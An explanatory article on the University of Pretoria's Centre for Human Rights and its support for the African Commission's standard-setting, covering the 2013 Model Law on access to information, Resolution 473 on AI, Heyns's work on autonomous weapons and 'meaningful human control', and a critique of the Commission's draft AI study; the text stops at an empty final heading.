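# The University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights and its work on artificial intelligence in Africa

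## The Centre and the African human rights system

The Centre for Human Rights is both a department of the law faculty at the University of Pretoria, in South Africa, and a non-governmental organisation (NGO). It teaches, publishes and campaigns on human rights across Africa. Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) consists largely of helping the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights write standards for governments. The Commission is the African Union (AU) body that oversees the continent's main human rights treaty. The largest such project is a study on AI that the Commission ordered in its Resolution 473 of February 2021. By then the Centre had been helping the Commission write standards on other subjects for years. The best-documented example is access to information, the public's right to see information held by the state and certain private bodies.

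### A department that is also an NGO

The Centre was founded in 1986, when South Africa was under apartheid. According to Devex's profile, *University of Pretoria, Centre for Human Rights*, its members met liberation movements outside the country and organised conferences, and during the transition they were technical advisers to the drafters of the new constitution. The Centre then expanded its work to the whole continent. UNESCO awarded it a prize for human rights education in 2006. The African Commission awarded the Centre its prize for civil society organisations in 2012, so the two bodies were on good terms long before AI became an issue.

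As a department, the Centre answers to the Faculty Board and through it to the university's Senate. The Centre's *2022 Annual Report* also describes a set of "NGO-like Units", which run research, training and campaigns on subjects such as disability, women's rights and digital rights. People often move between the Centre's academic side and these units. Tomiwa Ilori, for instance, received a doctorate in 2022 with a thesis on online harms and platform governance, and worked that year as a postdoctoral fellow with the digital rights unit.

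The Centre's reach across Africa comes from its teaching. In 2000 it started a master's degree in human rights and democratisation, the first to deal specifically with Africa. Students spend one semester in Pretoria and the next at a partner university elsewhere on the continent, in groups of two or three. The degree had 12 partner universities in 2022 and, according to the Centre's news pages, 13 in 2026. The Centre offers five master's programmes, from which 43 students graduated in 2022. Since 1992 it has also organised a yearly moot court, in which student teams argue an invented case as if before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. In 2026, 61 universities took part in Abidjan. Some graduates go on to one-year paid internships at AU human rights bodies, including the African Commission. Others have risen to senior posts in their own countries, such as Namibia's justice minister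 and a judge of Malawi's High Court, who received the Centre's alumni award in 2022.

The Centre houses an open-access publisher, Pretoria University Law Press, which publishes much of the literature on African human rights law, including books about instruments the Centre helped to make. Much of the Centre's funding comes from abroad. Its annual report lists the European Union and the Norwegian government as donors to the main master's degree, and the Open Society Foundations and the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund as donors to the master's degree on sexual and reproductive rights.

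The Centre had acting directors for nearly three years. Nkatha Murungi replaced Frans Viljoen, the director for many years, as acting director in September 2023, and Ebenezer Durojaye took over from her in April 2025 (*Prof Ebenezer Durojaye appointed as Acting Director of Centre for Human Rights*). In 2026 the Centre made Murungi its full director, the first woman in the post. *Professor Nkatha Murungi appointed Director of the Centre for Human Rights* describes her career in the rights of children, women and people with disabilities. She did not specialise in technology, and much of the AI work falls to the Expression, Information and Digital Rights Unit, which covers free speech, access to information and life online. The Centre's notices on digital rights show it working with UNESCO, the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) and the region's electoral commissions.

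### The African Charter and the African Commission

The African human rights system is based on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African heads of state adopted in Nairobi in June 1981 and which came into force in October 1986. By June 2021 the Charter bound 54 states, every AU member except Morocco, according to the *Guide to the African human rights system* (2021), which the Centre prepared with the African Commission. The Charter covers civil and political rights and the rights to health, work and education. Unusually, it gives rights to peoples as well as individuals. Articles 19 to 24 forbid the domination of one people by another and protect self-determination, control over natural resources, development, peace and a satisfactory environment. Article 21 also commits states to eliminate foreign economic exploitation, "particularly that practiced by international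 monopolies".

The African Commission began work in November 1987 and has its secretariat in Banjul, The Gambia. The AU's Assembly of heads of state elects the African Commission's eleven members, who serve six-year terms in their personal capacity. Article 45 of the Charter, as reproduced in the African Commission's *Soft Law Instruments of the ACHPR*, gives it a mandate to promote rights, protect them and interpret the Charter. Promotion includes undertaking studies, formulating principles and rules on which governments may base their legislation, and cooperating with other institutions concerned with human rights. A university centre's help in drafting a standard fits comfortably within this mandate, but Article 45 does not entitle a centre to that role.

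The African human rights system protects rights partly through state reports. Article 62 requires each state to report every two years on the laws and other measures by which it gives effect to the Charter. The African Commission questions the government's delegation in public and then adopts recommendations, which it calls concluding observations. Most governments are late. The Commission's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026) lists seven of 54 states as up to date and five as in the review cycle. Eighteen had more than three reports overdue, and six had never submitted one. The Centre also helps governments with this procedure. In August 2026 it helped São Tomé and Príncipe validate what will be the country's first report.

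The other route is the complaint, or "communication", which any person or NGO may bring against a state, normally after trying the national courts. In a 2001 decision on oil pollution in Ogoniland, the African Commission found Nigeria in breach of the Charter and held that governments must protect people from damage by private parties as well as refrain from doing damage themselves. Nobody can bring a complaint directly against a company, and the Commission's findings do not formally bind states. The Centre maintains in its guide that governments take serious note of them. In Kenya, for example, a decision on the eviction of the Endorois people set off a national debate about indigenous communities. The Centre also acknowledges that a government can decline to carry out the Commission's recommendations on its state report if it lacks the political will.

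Individual commissioners are responsible for particular subjects, some as special rapporteurs. The special rapporteur post on freedom of expression dates from 2004. In 2007 the African Commission added access to information to the mandate and appointed Pansy Tlakula, a South African lawyer, to the post, according to the Open Society Foundations' *The Right to Information in Africa*.

NGOs take part through observer status, which lets them address the public sessions. The Centre has this status, but so did 600 organisations by May 2026, and 62 of them made statements at that month's session. Observer status therefore cannot explain why the Centre, rather than another NGO, so often organises the drafting.

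### What the African Commission's texts do

Apart from deciding complaints, the African Commission works mainly through soft law, which guides states but does not bind them as a treaty does. AU Watch's *Soft Law Instruments* says that soft law texts can also guide the Commission's own policy on a subject. These texts serve quite different purposes.

A resolution is a short formal decision. It may recommend action, by condemning an abuse or urging governments to act. It may also give a commissioner a task and a deadline, as Resolution 473 does, and then it serves as the internal authority for the work that follows. A study collects facts and law on a subject and usually recommends what to do. It creates no duties, but it can provide the basis for a text with more detailed demands. In May 2026, for example, the African Commission adopted a study on climate change and, at the same session, a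 resolution to develop guidelines on climate and human rights. Two months later, it considered a proposal for a model law against lawsuits meant to silence critics and sent it back for revision so that a study would come first, according to its *Final communiqué of the 88th ordinary session of the ACHPR* (2026).

Guidelines set out the specific conduct that a general right requires of ministries, police forces or election bodies, which can then be judged against that standard. A general comment explains what an article of the Charter means. One on redress for torture victims, which appears in the African Commission's *Instrumentos não vinculativos da CADHP*, came from a request for authoritative guidance on Article 5. Of all these texts, the general comment is probably the closest to hard law. It is not binding, but it interprets a binding article, and a state that ignores the interpretation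 may find it used against the state when someone files a complaint.

A model law is a draft statute that national parliaments can adopt or adapt. It has no legal force in a country until that country's parliament enacts a version of it.

The African Commission has long relied more on custom than on rules to produce these texts. It did not take note of a draft standard procedure for developing them until May 2026.

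### How a standard gets written: the Model Law of 2013

A single sentence in Article 9 of the Charter gives everyone the right to receive information. It does not specify which offices must answer a request, how quickly, or what they may keep secret. The Model Law on Access to Information for Africa was an attempt to supply that detail, and it is the best example of how the Centre works.

The mandate came from Resolution 167 of 2010, which authorised Tlakula, as special rapporteur, to start developing a model law. The South African History Archive (SAHA), which took part, reported in *Model access to information law for Africa* (2011) that Tlakula and the Centre convened a panel of experts in October 2010. Viljoen dated the resolution to November. If both dates are right, the experts met some weeks before the work was formally authorised, which suggests that the Centre and the rapporteur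 helped to bring about the mandate as well as carry it out.

That first meeting led to a working group of about ten people. According to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, it included specialists from the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, the Open Society Justice Initiative and the South African Human Rights Commission. A smaller drafting group wrote the text. The Centre's project manager, Ololade Shyllon, was a member of the working group, so the Centre had a say in the content as well as arranging meetings. The title page of the *Draft Model Law for AU Member States on Access to Information* describes the text as prepared under the special rapporteur's auspices and "in partnership with" the Centre.

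Consultation took longer than drafting. The first draft went to the African Commission's session in Banjul in April 2011. The Centre's *Introductory consultation on the Draft Model Law for AU Member States* describes the public meeting that the Centre and Tlakula held there on 29 April to introduce it. Regional meetings followed in Mozambique, Kenya, Senegal and Tunisia between June 2011 and June 2012. The African Commission and the Centre put drafts on their websites and invited comments. The Centre for Law and Democracy and the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights sent in a written analysis of the draft, *Africa* (2011). The working group considered the feedback and revised the text.

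The African Commission approved the Model Law, its first on any subject, at an extraordinary session in February 2013 and launched it on 12 April. In a speech that day, which the Centre printed in its *Official launch of the Model Law on Access to Information in Africa* (2013), Viljoen described the Centre's role as coordination and named the Open Society Foundations as the main donor. He also said it had helped that Tlakula worked full-time at South Africa's Independent Electoral Commission, close to the Centre.

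Tlakula also used the Centre's word, "coordinated", in the preface to the Model Law, according to *African Model Access Law Issued by Rights Panel* (2013), a news report of its publication. SAHA's *Model Law on Access to Information officially launched* (2013) uses the same word. The Centre can fairly claim to have run the process and helped shape the text, but authority stayed with the African Commission throughout.

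In July 2014 Tlakula called on the head of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) to promote the Model Law and offer governments technical help (SADC 2014). In 2025 the African Commission counted 29 African countries with access to information laws and ordered a one-year study to prepare for updating the Model Law for the digital era, according to Media Rights Agenda's *ACHPR Initiates Study Preparatory to Updating Model Law on Access to Information*. The Centre's guide says the Model Law has guided numerous states. That may be true, but the number of national laws cannot show it, since a parliament may legislate under pressure from its own journalists or lenders without consulting the Model Law. Comparing the wording of national laws with the Model Law and asking the drafters what they used would provide better evidence. The Centre did bring researchers together to study the Model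 Law's influence, and its press published their essays as *Model Law on Access to Information for Africa and other regional instruments*, though the Centre had itself helped make the Model Law.

### From the 2017 Guidelines to the election reports

In 2017 the African Commission adopted a second text in the same field, the Guidelines on Access to Information and Elections in Africa. The Centre's part in writing them is less clear than its part in the Model Law. In the foreword to the 2021 guide, Viljoen listed the Model Law among the Centre's contributions to the special rapporteur's work, but not the Guidelines. According to the Centre's *Advocacy for a Model Law on Access to Information and Elections*, its staff presented the Guidelines to a committee of the Pan-African Parliament, the AU's legislative organ, in August 2019 and raised the possibility of turning them into a model law.

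The Centre has since begun to check whether countries follow the Guidelines. Its reports look at proactive disclosure, which means publishing information without waiting for a request. The report on Zimbabwe, produced with MISA's Zimbabwean branch, covers the elections of 23 August 2023 and draws on qualitative research from July to October of that year. Its central finding, as far as the Centre's launch notice shows, is a pattern of non-disclosure during the electoral cycle that left gaps in information and affected civic education, accountability and public participation. The notice does not name the bodies at fault or quantify the failures.

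A companion report on Mozambique's 2024 general elections followed on 3 September 2026, with MISA Mozambique as partner. The short launch notice includes no finding on whether Mozambique complied. The Zimbabwe report appeared more than two and a half years after the vote, and the Mozambique report nearly two years after. Both came too late to help voters in the elections they examined, so their practical value depends on whether electoral commissions, parties and the media change what they publish before the next elections.

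## Resolution 473: its origins and what it asks for

The African Commission adopted Resolution 473 on 25 February 2021, at an online extraordinary session. The resolution covers AI of every kind, from weapons to social media. Its central idea, that people must keep "meaningful human control" over machines, comes from an earlier debate about weapons that select their own targets. Christof Heyns, a former director of the Centre, did much to start that debate.

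### Heyns and autonomous weapons

Heyns directed the Centre from January 1999 to October 2006, as Viljoen, Fombad and colleagues (2022) record in *A Life Interrupted*, a book in his memory. From 2010 to 2016 he was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports on unlawful killings to the UN Human Rights Council. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) dealt with "lethal autonomous robotics", weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Council debated the report on 30 May 2013. The campaign group Article 36 says in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* that this was the first time governments had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum.

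Heyns accepted that robots could sometimes behave better than soldiers, since they do not kill out of revenge and can hold their fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. But he doubted that they could recognise surrender or weigh likely civilian deaths against military advantage, as the laws of war require. He also foresaw a gap in responsibility, since it might be impractical or unfair to punish the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander for a death that none of them had chosen.

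Heyns's deepest objection was moral and would apply even to a robot that obeyed the law perfectly. He held that a human must make any decision to kill and bear responsibility for each life lost. He wrote that if it is inherently wrong to leave that decision to a machine, no degree of technical competence can justify the weapons. He asked states to suspend at least the testing, production, transfer and use of them until they had agreed on an international framework.

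The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the 2013 report, but Heyns was using it a year later. He described a duty on states to ensure such control over "every individual attack or use of force" as perhaps the most promising line of thinking, and added that he and others were still working out what it would mean in practice. The remark appears in the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014). Heyns worked at that institute, which is also at the University of Pretoria, and had held his first expert consultation on the subject there in 2012. He therefore wrote the 2013 report in a UN post, as a former director of the Centre, and the Centre cannot take institutional credit for it.

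### The general comment on the right to life

The Centre did contribute to the African Commission's next step, a general comment on Article 4 of the Charter, which protects the right to life. The Commission's working group on the death penalty and unlawful killings decided to write the comment in July 2014. It asked the Centre's Unlawful Killings Unit for technical assistance, according to the Centre's *New guidance on the right to life from the African Commission*. That October the unit supplied a *Resource Pack on the Right to Life in International and National Instruments* (2014), a collection of treaties, judgments, UN reports and constitutional provisions for the working group to use.

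The pack's table of contents has no entry for autonomous weapons and does not list Heyns's 2013 report. Heyns is a more likely source of the idea. Viljoen and colleagues note that he advised the African Commission on the general comment and belonged to the working group. The Commission also thanked him by name in the preface. There is no record of who wrote the sentence on machines.

The African Commission adopted the text, *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter*, in November 2015. Under paragraph 35, which covers war, any autonomy a machine has in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". Paragraph 31, which covers policing, is stricter. Officers who use advanced technology "must remain personally in control" of the release of force. So by 2015 the African Commission had extended the idea of human control beyond war, but only to other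 uses of force.

In the same document it wrote that it was setting out its view of a right that everyone already recognised, not creating new standards. But in 2021 it called human control an "emerging norm", which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled.

### The seven operative paragraphs

Resolution 473, the African Commission's *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), opens with twenty preambular paragraphs. One quotes the general comment, and another quotes a 2018 statement at UN talks on autonomous weapons, in which African governments called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" for people to give up control to machines. Most of the preamble, though, is about civilian life: deepfakes, hate speech, data protection, and the effects of AI on work, health and social security. The Commission also observed that no comprehensive framework governs AI companies' operations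 in Africa.

The seven operative paragraphs that follow contain the actual requests.

| Paragraph | Addressee | Verb | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States party to the Charter | "Calls on" | Ensure that the development and use of AI are compatible with the Charter, under eleven principles that range from human dignity to economic development |
| 2 | States party | "Urges" | Ensure that imported technology fits African needs, and give serious consideration to African values in AI governance |
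| 3 | States party | "Urges" | Ensure transparency, and decisions that the people affected can easily understand |
| 4 | States party | "Calls on" | Work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework |
| 5 | The AU and regional bodies | "Calls on" | Put AI on their agendas urgently, with a view to a regional regulatory framework |
| 6 | States party | "Appeals to" | Keep AI with far-reaching consequences under meaningful human control |
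| 7 | The African Commission itself | "Commits to" | Undertake a study, with an African Group of Experts, in order to develop guidelines and norms |

In ordinary usage, "urges" is stronger than "calls on", and "appeals to" is closest to a plea. The African Commission therefore used its softest verb for its most ambitious request, although it wrote in the same sentence that such technologies "must" remain under human control. Perhaps it expected governments to resist, or perhaps the drafters wanted variety. The difference is mainly one of tone, since a resolution does not bind states. The only commitment in the resolution is the African Commission's own, in paragraph 7.

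The resolution addresses all its requests to governments or African institutions, not to companies, although its preamble names "Google, Amazon, Facebook and Android" as a source of concern. This follows from the Charter, which holds states responsible for the conduct of private firms. The resolution therefore depends on governments to regulate some of the world's largest companies, but the African Commission did not suggest how a small state might do that.

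### Imported technology and "global epistemic injustice"

Paragraph 2, the most distinctively African of the seven, responds to the fact that Africa imports most of its AI. In it, the African Commission asks states to ensure that "all" AI from other continents suits the African context or is adjusted to fit Africa's needs. The Commission's draft *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) later explained that this means systems have to work in African languages and allow for weak infrastructure and users with little digital experience. The draft also warns that heavy dependence on imported systems could expose African countries to outside influence.

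A health ministry that buys a diagnostic system can write such conditions into the contract. Paragraph 2 seems harder to apply to a chatbot that people reach over the internet, because no official approves the import. The resolution does not specify who should pay for the adaptation or who decides whether it is good enough. A strict rule could also backfire in small markets, where a supplier may stay away rather than build a version for a language with few speakers.

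The same paragraph asks states to consider African values to address "the global epistemic injustice that currently exists". In philosophy, epistemic injustice is a wrong done to people as knowers, for instance when others discount what they say because of who they are. The African Commission did not define the term, but the preamble suggests what it meant. The preamble calls for Africans to take part in making international AI policy, and for global frameworks to take account of Ubuntu (explained in a footnote as the shared humanity that connects people), communitarian ethos and freedom from domination.

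The remedy in paragraph 2 is limited because it is addressed to African governments, which are not the ones ignoring African views. They can change their own laws and press their case in negotiations, but they cannot make anyone else listen. Some of the listed values also give clearer guidance than others. An article of the Charter covers freedom from domination, but ubuntu has no such legal content. As a communal ethic, it might favour sharing data for the common good where the right to privacy would forbid it, and the resolution offers no way to settle such a conflict.

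### Decisions that people can understand

In paragraph 3, the African Commission asks for openness about where governments and firms use AI, and for decisions that are "easily understandable to those affected". The second standard is demanding because a refused applicant, not just an engineer or a regulator, must be able to understand the explanation. In a country with many languages and uneven schooling, a technically accurate document in English would often fail to meet it.

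An explanation can cover a single decision without covering the whole system. A benefits office can tell a claimant that it refused a payment because its records list a second income, and the claimant can then dispute the record. With complex models, however, the stated reason may be a simplification that does not match how the system reached its result. The African Commission did not address that problem, nor did it include a right to challenge the decision, without which an explanation may be of little use to the recipient.

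### Does a rule for weapons fit a loan?

In the first of paragraph 6's two sentences, the African Commission appeals to states to keep AI under meaningful human control where it has "far reaching consequences for humans". In the second, it proposes to codify human control over AI as a human rights principle, without that limit. Read literally, the second sentence would cover even a spelling checker. The narrower reading makes more sense, but it still covers far more than weapons. In the preamble, the Commission mentions "commercial decision-making" among the uses that affect Charter rights, and expresses concern about algorithms that take down online content. The principle could therefore plausibly cover credit scoring, which estimates whether a borrower will repay, and content moderation, which decides what stays on a platform.

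Heyns's 2013 report partly supports this extension. In it, he wrote that most legal and moral codes expect humans to decide when the outcome may be death or "other grave consequences". He contrasted the work of a line umpire, which a machine can do, with that of a court, which requires value judgements. But he also treated killing as a special case, pointing out that the robots already assisting in surgery and rescue work did not make the decision to kill.

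The argument from dignity is the hardest to transfer from weapons to other uses of AI. Heyns (2017) maintained that the rights to life and dignity count against fully autonomous weapons even if machines become better than people at targeting and could save many lives. Few people would say the same of credit decisions. If an automated score turned away fewer reliable borrowers than a bank manager and discriminated less, insisting that the manager decide would hurt the people the principle should protect.

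Responsibility is also easier to assign. A court can hold a bank liable for a discriminatory refusal without identifying the employee or programmer at fault, whereas a war crimes conviction requires a guilty individual. The bank can also reconsider its decision, and a platform can restore a post. But some losses are permanent, and the African Commission warned that automated take-downs may affect evidence of human rights abuse.

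Scale matters most, because Heyns wanted human control over each attack, and a large platform handles far too many posts for a person to review each one before the system acts. People can instead set the rules, measure the errors, hear appeals and switch the system off. Heyns used the term "wider loop" for a similar arrangement for weapons, in which humans set the goals and decide when to activate the machine, and he did not think it was enough. In content moderation, "meaningful human control" would therefore have to mean the kind of arrangement he rejected for weapons.

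One of his warnings does apply well to other systems. A supervisor with the power to override a robot may be unable to use that power, because the machine acts too fast or the supervisor cannot see the information behind its choice. A loan officer who confirms a score without knowing the reasons for it is in much the same position. Outside weapons, the principle works much better as a requirement that somebody have the knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop a system than as a requirement that a person make every decision. The African Commission did not say which of these it meant.

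### What the African Commission left open

The resolution defines only shallowfakes (media altered with simple editing software), deepfakes and Ubuntu, all in footnotes. It does not define AI, "far reaching consequences" or meaningful human control. The African Commission acknowledged in the draft study that some of the resolution's key terms needed definitions.

Paragraph 7 is just as open. It sets no deadline for the study, puts no commissioner in charge, and does not specify who would choose the African Group of Experts. The African Commission had been more specific in August 2020 when, as Viljoen and colleagues describe, it gave its focal point on human rights in conflict two tasks concerning states of emergency, one for the short term and one for later. The Commission opened a draft study for comment four years after Resolution 473.

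### The Centre's response, and whether it helped with the drafting

The Centre for Human Rights (2021) welcomed the resolution in a press statement on 18 March, three weeks after its adoption. It praised the promise of a study leading to guidelines, which it hoped would help lawmakers deal with AI. It observed that the private sector was leading the adoption of these technologies in Africa and that governments were becoming interested too. The statement does not discuss human control or epistemic injustice. Frans Viljoen, then the director, said it was important that African civil society and academics "actively participate in shaping" a world that AI would increasingly influence.

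The statement also mentions #Tech4Rights, a campaign the Centre was already running. It aimed to make African voices more distinct in discussions of what AI and other emerging technologies mean for human rights on the continent. The preamble to Resolution 473 similarly calls for African participation, but this concern was common by 2021, so the resemblance is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

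There is no public evidence that the Centre helped draft Resolution 473. The text names no drafters, and the Centre claimed no part in it, although it had publicised its help with the general comment and with the Model Law on access to information. This makes a formal role somewhat less likely but does not rule out informal advice.

Thompson Chengeta, a doctoral student of Heyns's who helped write the 2013 report, later became the lead campaigner for Africa in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to the Centre's *Thompson Chengeta*. Dersso (2025), in *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point*, names Chengeta as the consultant who was helping to develop the AI study "through the Centre for Human Rights". This acknowledgement concerns the study and does not show that Chengeta or the Centre helped write the resolution that ordered it.

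## The draft study on AI: how it was made and what it argues

The draft study that followed from Resolution 473 is 123 pages long, with more than 550 footnotes, and covers almost every right in the African Charter. Its drafters treat AI as a matter of power between peoples as well as of individual rights, and they want the AU to eventually adopt a binding treaty. As of July 2026, the African Commission had not recorded the study as adopted.

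### How the African Commission made the draft

Work on the draft study began with an inception meeting in 2023. Experts met in Nairobi in May 2024 to validate an early version, and the African Commission held a wider consultation in Kigali on 30 September and 1 October. The versions circulated before those two meetings were substantially longer than the published one, according to *Comments and Input*. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which works on the laws that govern civil society, submitted this document jointly with four members of the Digital Rights Alliance Africa. The African Commission released the draft on 8 April 2025 (ICNL 2025) and asked for comments by 8 May.

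Commissioners Solomon Ayele Dersso (the Focal Point) and Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo led the study. In its notice inviting comments, the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria, describes its own role as technical support, including organising the inception meeting and the expert meetings. The draft does not mention the Centre, and the Centre does not say in the notice who wrote the draft.

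The draft names no author either. The best clue is that Dersso named Chengeta as the consultant working through the Centre. The footnotes also cite at least six of Chengeta's publications, mostly on autonomous weapons, so he probably wrote a good deal of the text. He may not have written all of it, as ICNL addresses "the drafters" in the plural and the quality is uneven enough to suggest several writers. If Chengeta was the main author, the Centre's support went well beyond logistics, but there is no public record of which passages came from him, the Centre's staff or the commissioners.

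### Method and order

The drafters combined a literature review with legal analysis, interviews, workshops and a comparison of African approaches with those of other regions. They also drew on critical race theory, feminism and decolonial theory, which are used to identify the power relations behind apparently neutral rules. This helps explain why the African Commission's draft focuses more on the ownership of AI systems than on their accuracy.

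Much of the evidence comes from the consultations. The drafters often write that "stakeholders" noted a risk and cite the Kigali meeting in a footnote, but they rarely say who spoke. Two exceptions are Ulises Mejias, a scholar who spoke about data extraction, and Lawrence Mute, a commissioner who warned that machines could remove human contact from the care of disabled people. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a point came from a government, a company or a single activist, or whether anyone at the meeting disagreed.

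The draft opens with an introduction and a survey of African treaties and institutions. It then covers civil and political rights, the rights to property, work, health and education, peoples' rights, and the rights of children, women, older people, people with disabilities and sexual minorities. The final part, on governance, contains the recommendations. It is Part VII on the contents page but Part VI in the body, apparently because the drafters merged two parts and did not update the contents page, which still shows error messages from the word processor.

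ICNL objects that the survey of treaties seldom explains how each one relates to AI. The passage on displaced people supports this criticism. Its heading names the Refugee Convention and the Kampala Convention, but the drafters discuss only the Kampala Convention, which protects people displaced within their own countries. They add little beyond a warning about misuse and the hope that AI might help distribute aid.

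### Individual rights

For most rights, the drafters list opportunities and then risks. This format is balanced, but it leaves contradictions unresolved. In the education chapter, for example, they write that automated tutors can ease staff shortages, but two pages later they report that Africa has no shortage of teachers and lacks only the resources to support them.

The draft study rules out all algorithmic decisions on lethal force, because deciding whether force is necessary takes human judgement of the situation. It suggests that predictive policing, which forecasts crime from past data, could reduce wrongful arrests, and that facial recognition could protect people at demonstrations, but it warns that both may reproduce discrimination. It concludes that at demonstrations the risks may outweigh the advantages. Even so, it recommends no specific limit on facial recognition and only raises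 the possibility that a later treaty protocol might cover surveillance. ICNL goes much further, calling on governments to stop using facial recognition until comprehensive safeguards exist.

The chapter is more precise on discrimination. Many governments promise "mitigation of bias" in their AI strategies, but the drafters point out that human rights treaties require states to prohibit and eliminate discrimination, which is a stricter duty than reducing it. They add that "algorithmic fairness" relies on statistical measures, whereas discrimination law depends on context. This distinction is useful because a lender could halve the gap between its refusal rates for men and women without showing that the remaining gap is lawful. Engineers still need to measure and reduce bias, though, since a regulator would struggle to find unlawful discrimination without such measurements.

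The draft's largest gap is privacy, which has no section of its own, although the drafters mention it under liberty, assembly, work and health. The Charter has no article on privacy either, but ICNL points out that the African Commission has repeatedly treated it as implied by other Charter rights. ICNL asks for a proper discussion of surveillance and data protection. It also observes that the section headed "freedom of association and assembly" deals only with assembly. Leaving out association matters to NGOs because a government could use AI to track their funding and activities.

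ICNL also complains that the chapter on civil and political rights lacks specific African examples. That is a little harsh, since the drafters mention Fastagger, a Kenyan start-up whose software lets AI run on cheap phones, though this example doesn't show anyone's rights being harmed. ICNL suggests looking at the use of AI in elections and the policing of protests in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda. It also wants the study to cover sexually explicit deepfakes made to humiliate women who are journalists, politicians or human rights defenders.

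MISA's *African Commission study on AI and emerging technologies in Africa* (2025) does not directly criticize the draft. MISA, the Centre's partner on the election reports, mostly restates the draft's lists of benefits and harms, but it insists that Africans should drive the policies that regulate these technologies. It also calls for fairness audits, which check a system for discriminatory results. The draft mentions these audits in its discussion of equality but not in its recommendations.

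### The killing of an Ethiopian professor

In their section on online harms, the drafters refer to an Ethiopian professor who was killed during the war in Tigray, after incitement to violence had spread widely on social media. They present the death as an example of how some platforms' profit-driven use of learning algorithms stokes violence. They name neither the professor nor the platform in the main text, but in a footnote they cite a 2022 article about "a major new case against Facebook".

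The drafters mention the case in one sentence and do not return to it, even in discussing the right to life, where they write mostly about weapons. The case is nevertheless a good test of their three most ambitious legal arguments, because it involves an African victim, a foreign company and an automated system that may have spread the posts.

### Data extraction as domination

The first argument starts from Article 19 of the Charter, which forbids the domination of one people by another. AI depends on data, and companies, mostly from outside Africa, collect it from Africans, often without proper consent, and keep the profits. The drafters compare this with the colonial extraction of raw materials. They conclude that "data colonialism", a term they connect with the work of Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, is inconsistent with the Charter. Elsewhere they treat data as property under Article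 14 and warn that foreign control of data and infrastructure threatens peoples' right under Article 21 to dispose freely of their wealth and natural resources.

Article 19 is hard to apply because a company is not a people and its shareholders may live anywhere. Article 21 looks more promising because it mentions foreign economic exploitation and international monopolies, but a lawyer would still have to show that data are part of a people's wealth or natural resources. Unlike copper, data can be copied while the original stays where it was, so Africans lose control over how the data are used and a share of the gains. The comparison with colonialism therefore describes unequal bargaining power better than it describes theft.

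The drafters' call for AI developers to use more African data also complicates their argument about exploitation. They complain that datasets leave out African languages, older people and people with disabilities. They praise an open dataset of spoken Kinyarwanda from the Rwandan start-up Digital Umuganda and urge research institutions to make their datasets openly available. But a foreign company can train a model on open data without paying anyone. The drafters describe exploitation as the misuse of people's data for profit without their consent or without benefit to them, but do not say whether consent alone would make the practice acceptable, or who could consent on behalf of a people. Without those answers, the argument provides no way to distinguish a language project that Rwandans welcome from one that exploits them.

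It also offers little help to the professor's family. If Facebook did wrong, it did so by spreading posts rather than by collecting data, though a ranking system does learn from its users' behaviour. The right to life in Article 4 describes the harm far more directly than domination does, although one could call it domination when a foreign company decides what Ethiopians see during a war.

### Duties for companies and machines

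The Charter is unusual in that Articles 27 to 29 give individuals duties towards their families, their society and the state. Early in the study, the drafters observe that these duties were designed for human beings and ask whether they could extend to companies or to "AI entities themselves". In the governance part, they conclude that the duties can bind technology developers, including companies. They give no legal reasoning for this and instead turn to non-binding guidelines on business and human rights from the UN, the AU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They never say whether the duties could extend to AI systems.

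The case for including companies is reasonable. The drafters note that human rights law developed on the assumption that the state held most of the power over people's lives, and large technology companies have weakened that assumption. But the Charter's duties are a poor source of rules for business. The duty to care for one's parents, for example, cannot apply to a company. Article 29 also includes a duty not to compromise the security of the state, which a government could invoke to make a platform remove criticism or hand over information about users. Such a reading would encourage the surveillance that the drafters warn about elsewhere.

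A corporate duty would also be difficult to enforce. The African Commission cannot hear complaints against companies, so the duty would have practical effect only through national laws and courts.

The case for extending duties to AI systems is much weaker. A system has no money to compensate a victim, and its owner could shift the blame onto it. The drafters already fear that autonomous weapons and surgical robots will make it hard to hold anyone responsible, and giving the machines duties would make it harder.

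In the professor's case, a corporate duty would at least direct a court to the right facts, such as whether the company employed enough moderators who understood the local languages, whether its ranking system gave the posts a larger audience, and how it responded when users reported them. The court could examine these facts and order the company to pay damages or change its practices without the algorithm having duties of its own.

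### When the developer is abroad

The third argument concerns state obligations when the technology comes from another continent. The drafters question whether the Charter is adequate for this and write that it must "evolve". They want states to hold foreign companies accountable for their operations in African territory. They also cite the African Commission's position that a state's duty to protect life can extend beyond its borders, and the rule in international law against helping another state commit a wrongful act.

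The drafters tend to conflate these rules, which apply to different situations. When a system harms people in an African country, that country's government must protect them, wherever the company behind it is based. The Ogoniland decision already established that duty, so no new doctrine is necessary. The Charter's reach beyond borders matters when an African state affects people abroad, for instance by exporting surveillance software. The United States and China, where many large developers are based, have no obligations under the Charter because neither is a party to it. A government that merely fails to regulate a company is not obviously helping another state to break the law.

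In the professor's case, this means that Ethiopia had the clearest obligation under the Charter to protect his life and investigate his death. The African Commission can raise such matters when it examines state reports. It considered Ethiopia's report in May 2025 (African Commission, *Final Communiqué of the 83rd Ordinary Session*, 2025), the month comments on the draft closed. However, a government fighting a war is unlikely to be neutral when it regulates what people write about that war.

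The United States, where Facebook's parent company has its headquarters, had no obligations to the professor under the Charter. His family would therefore need a national court that accepts jurisdiction over the company and can enforce a judgment against it. The drafters do not explain how African states could make that easier. A treaty could help, for example by requiring large platforms to appoint legal representatives in Africa and by committing governments to enforce one another's judgments.

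### What the drafters recommend

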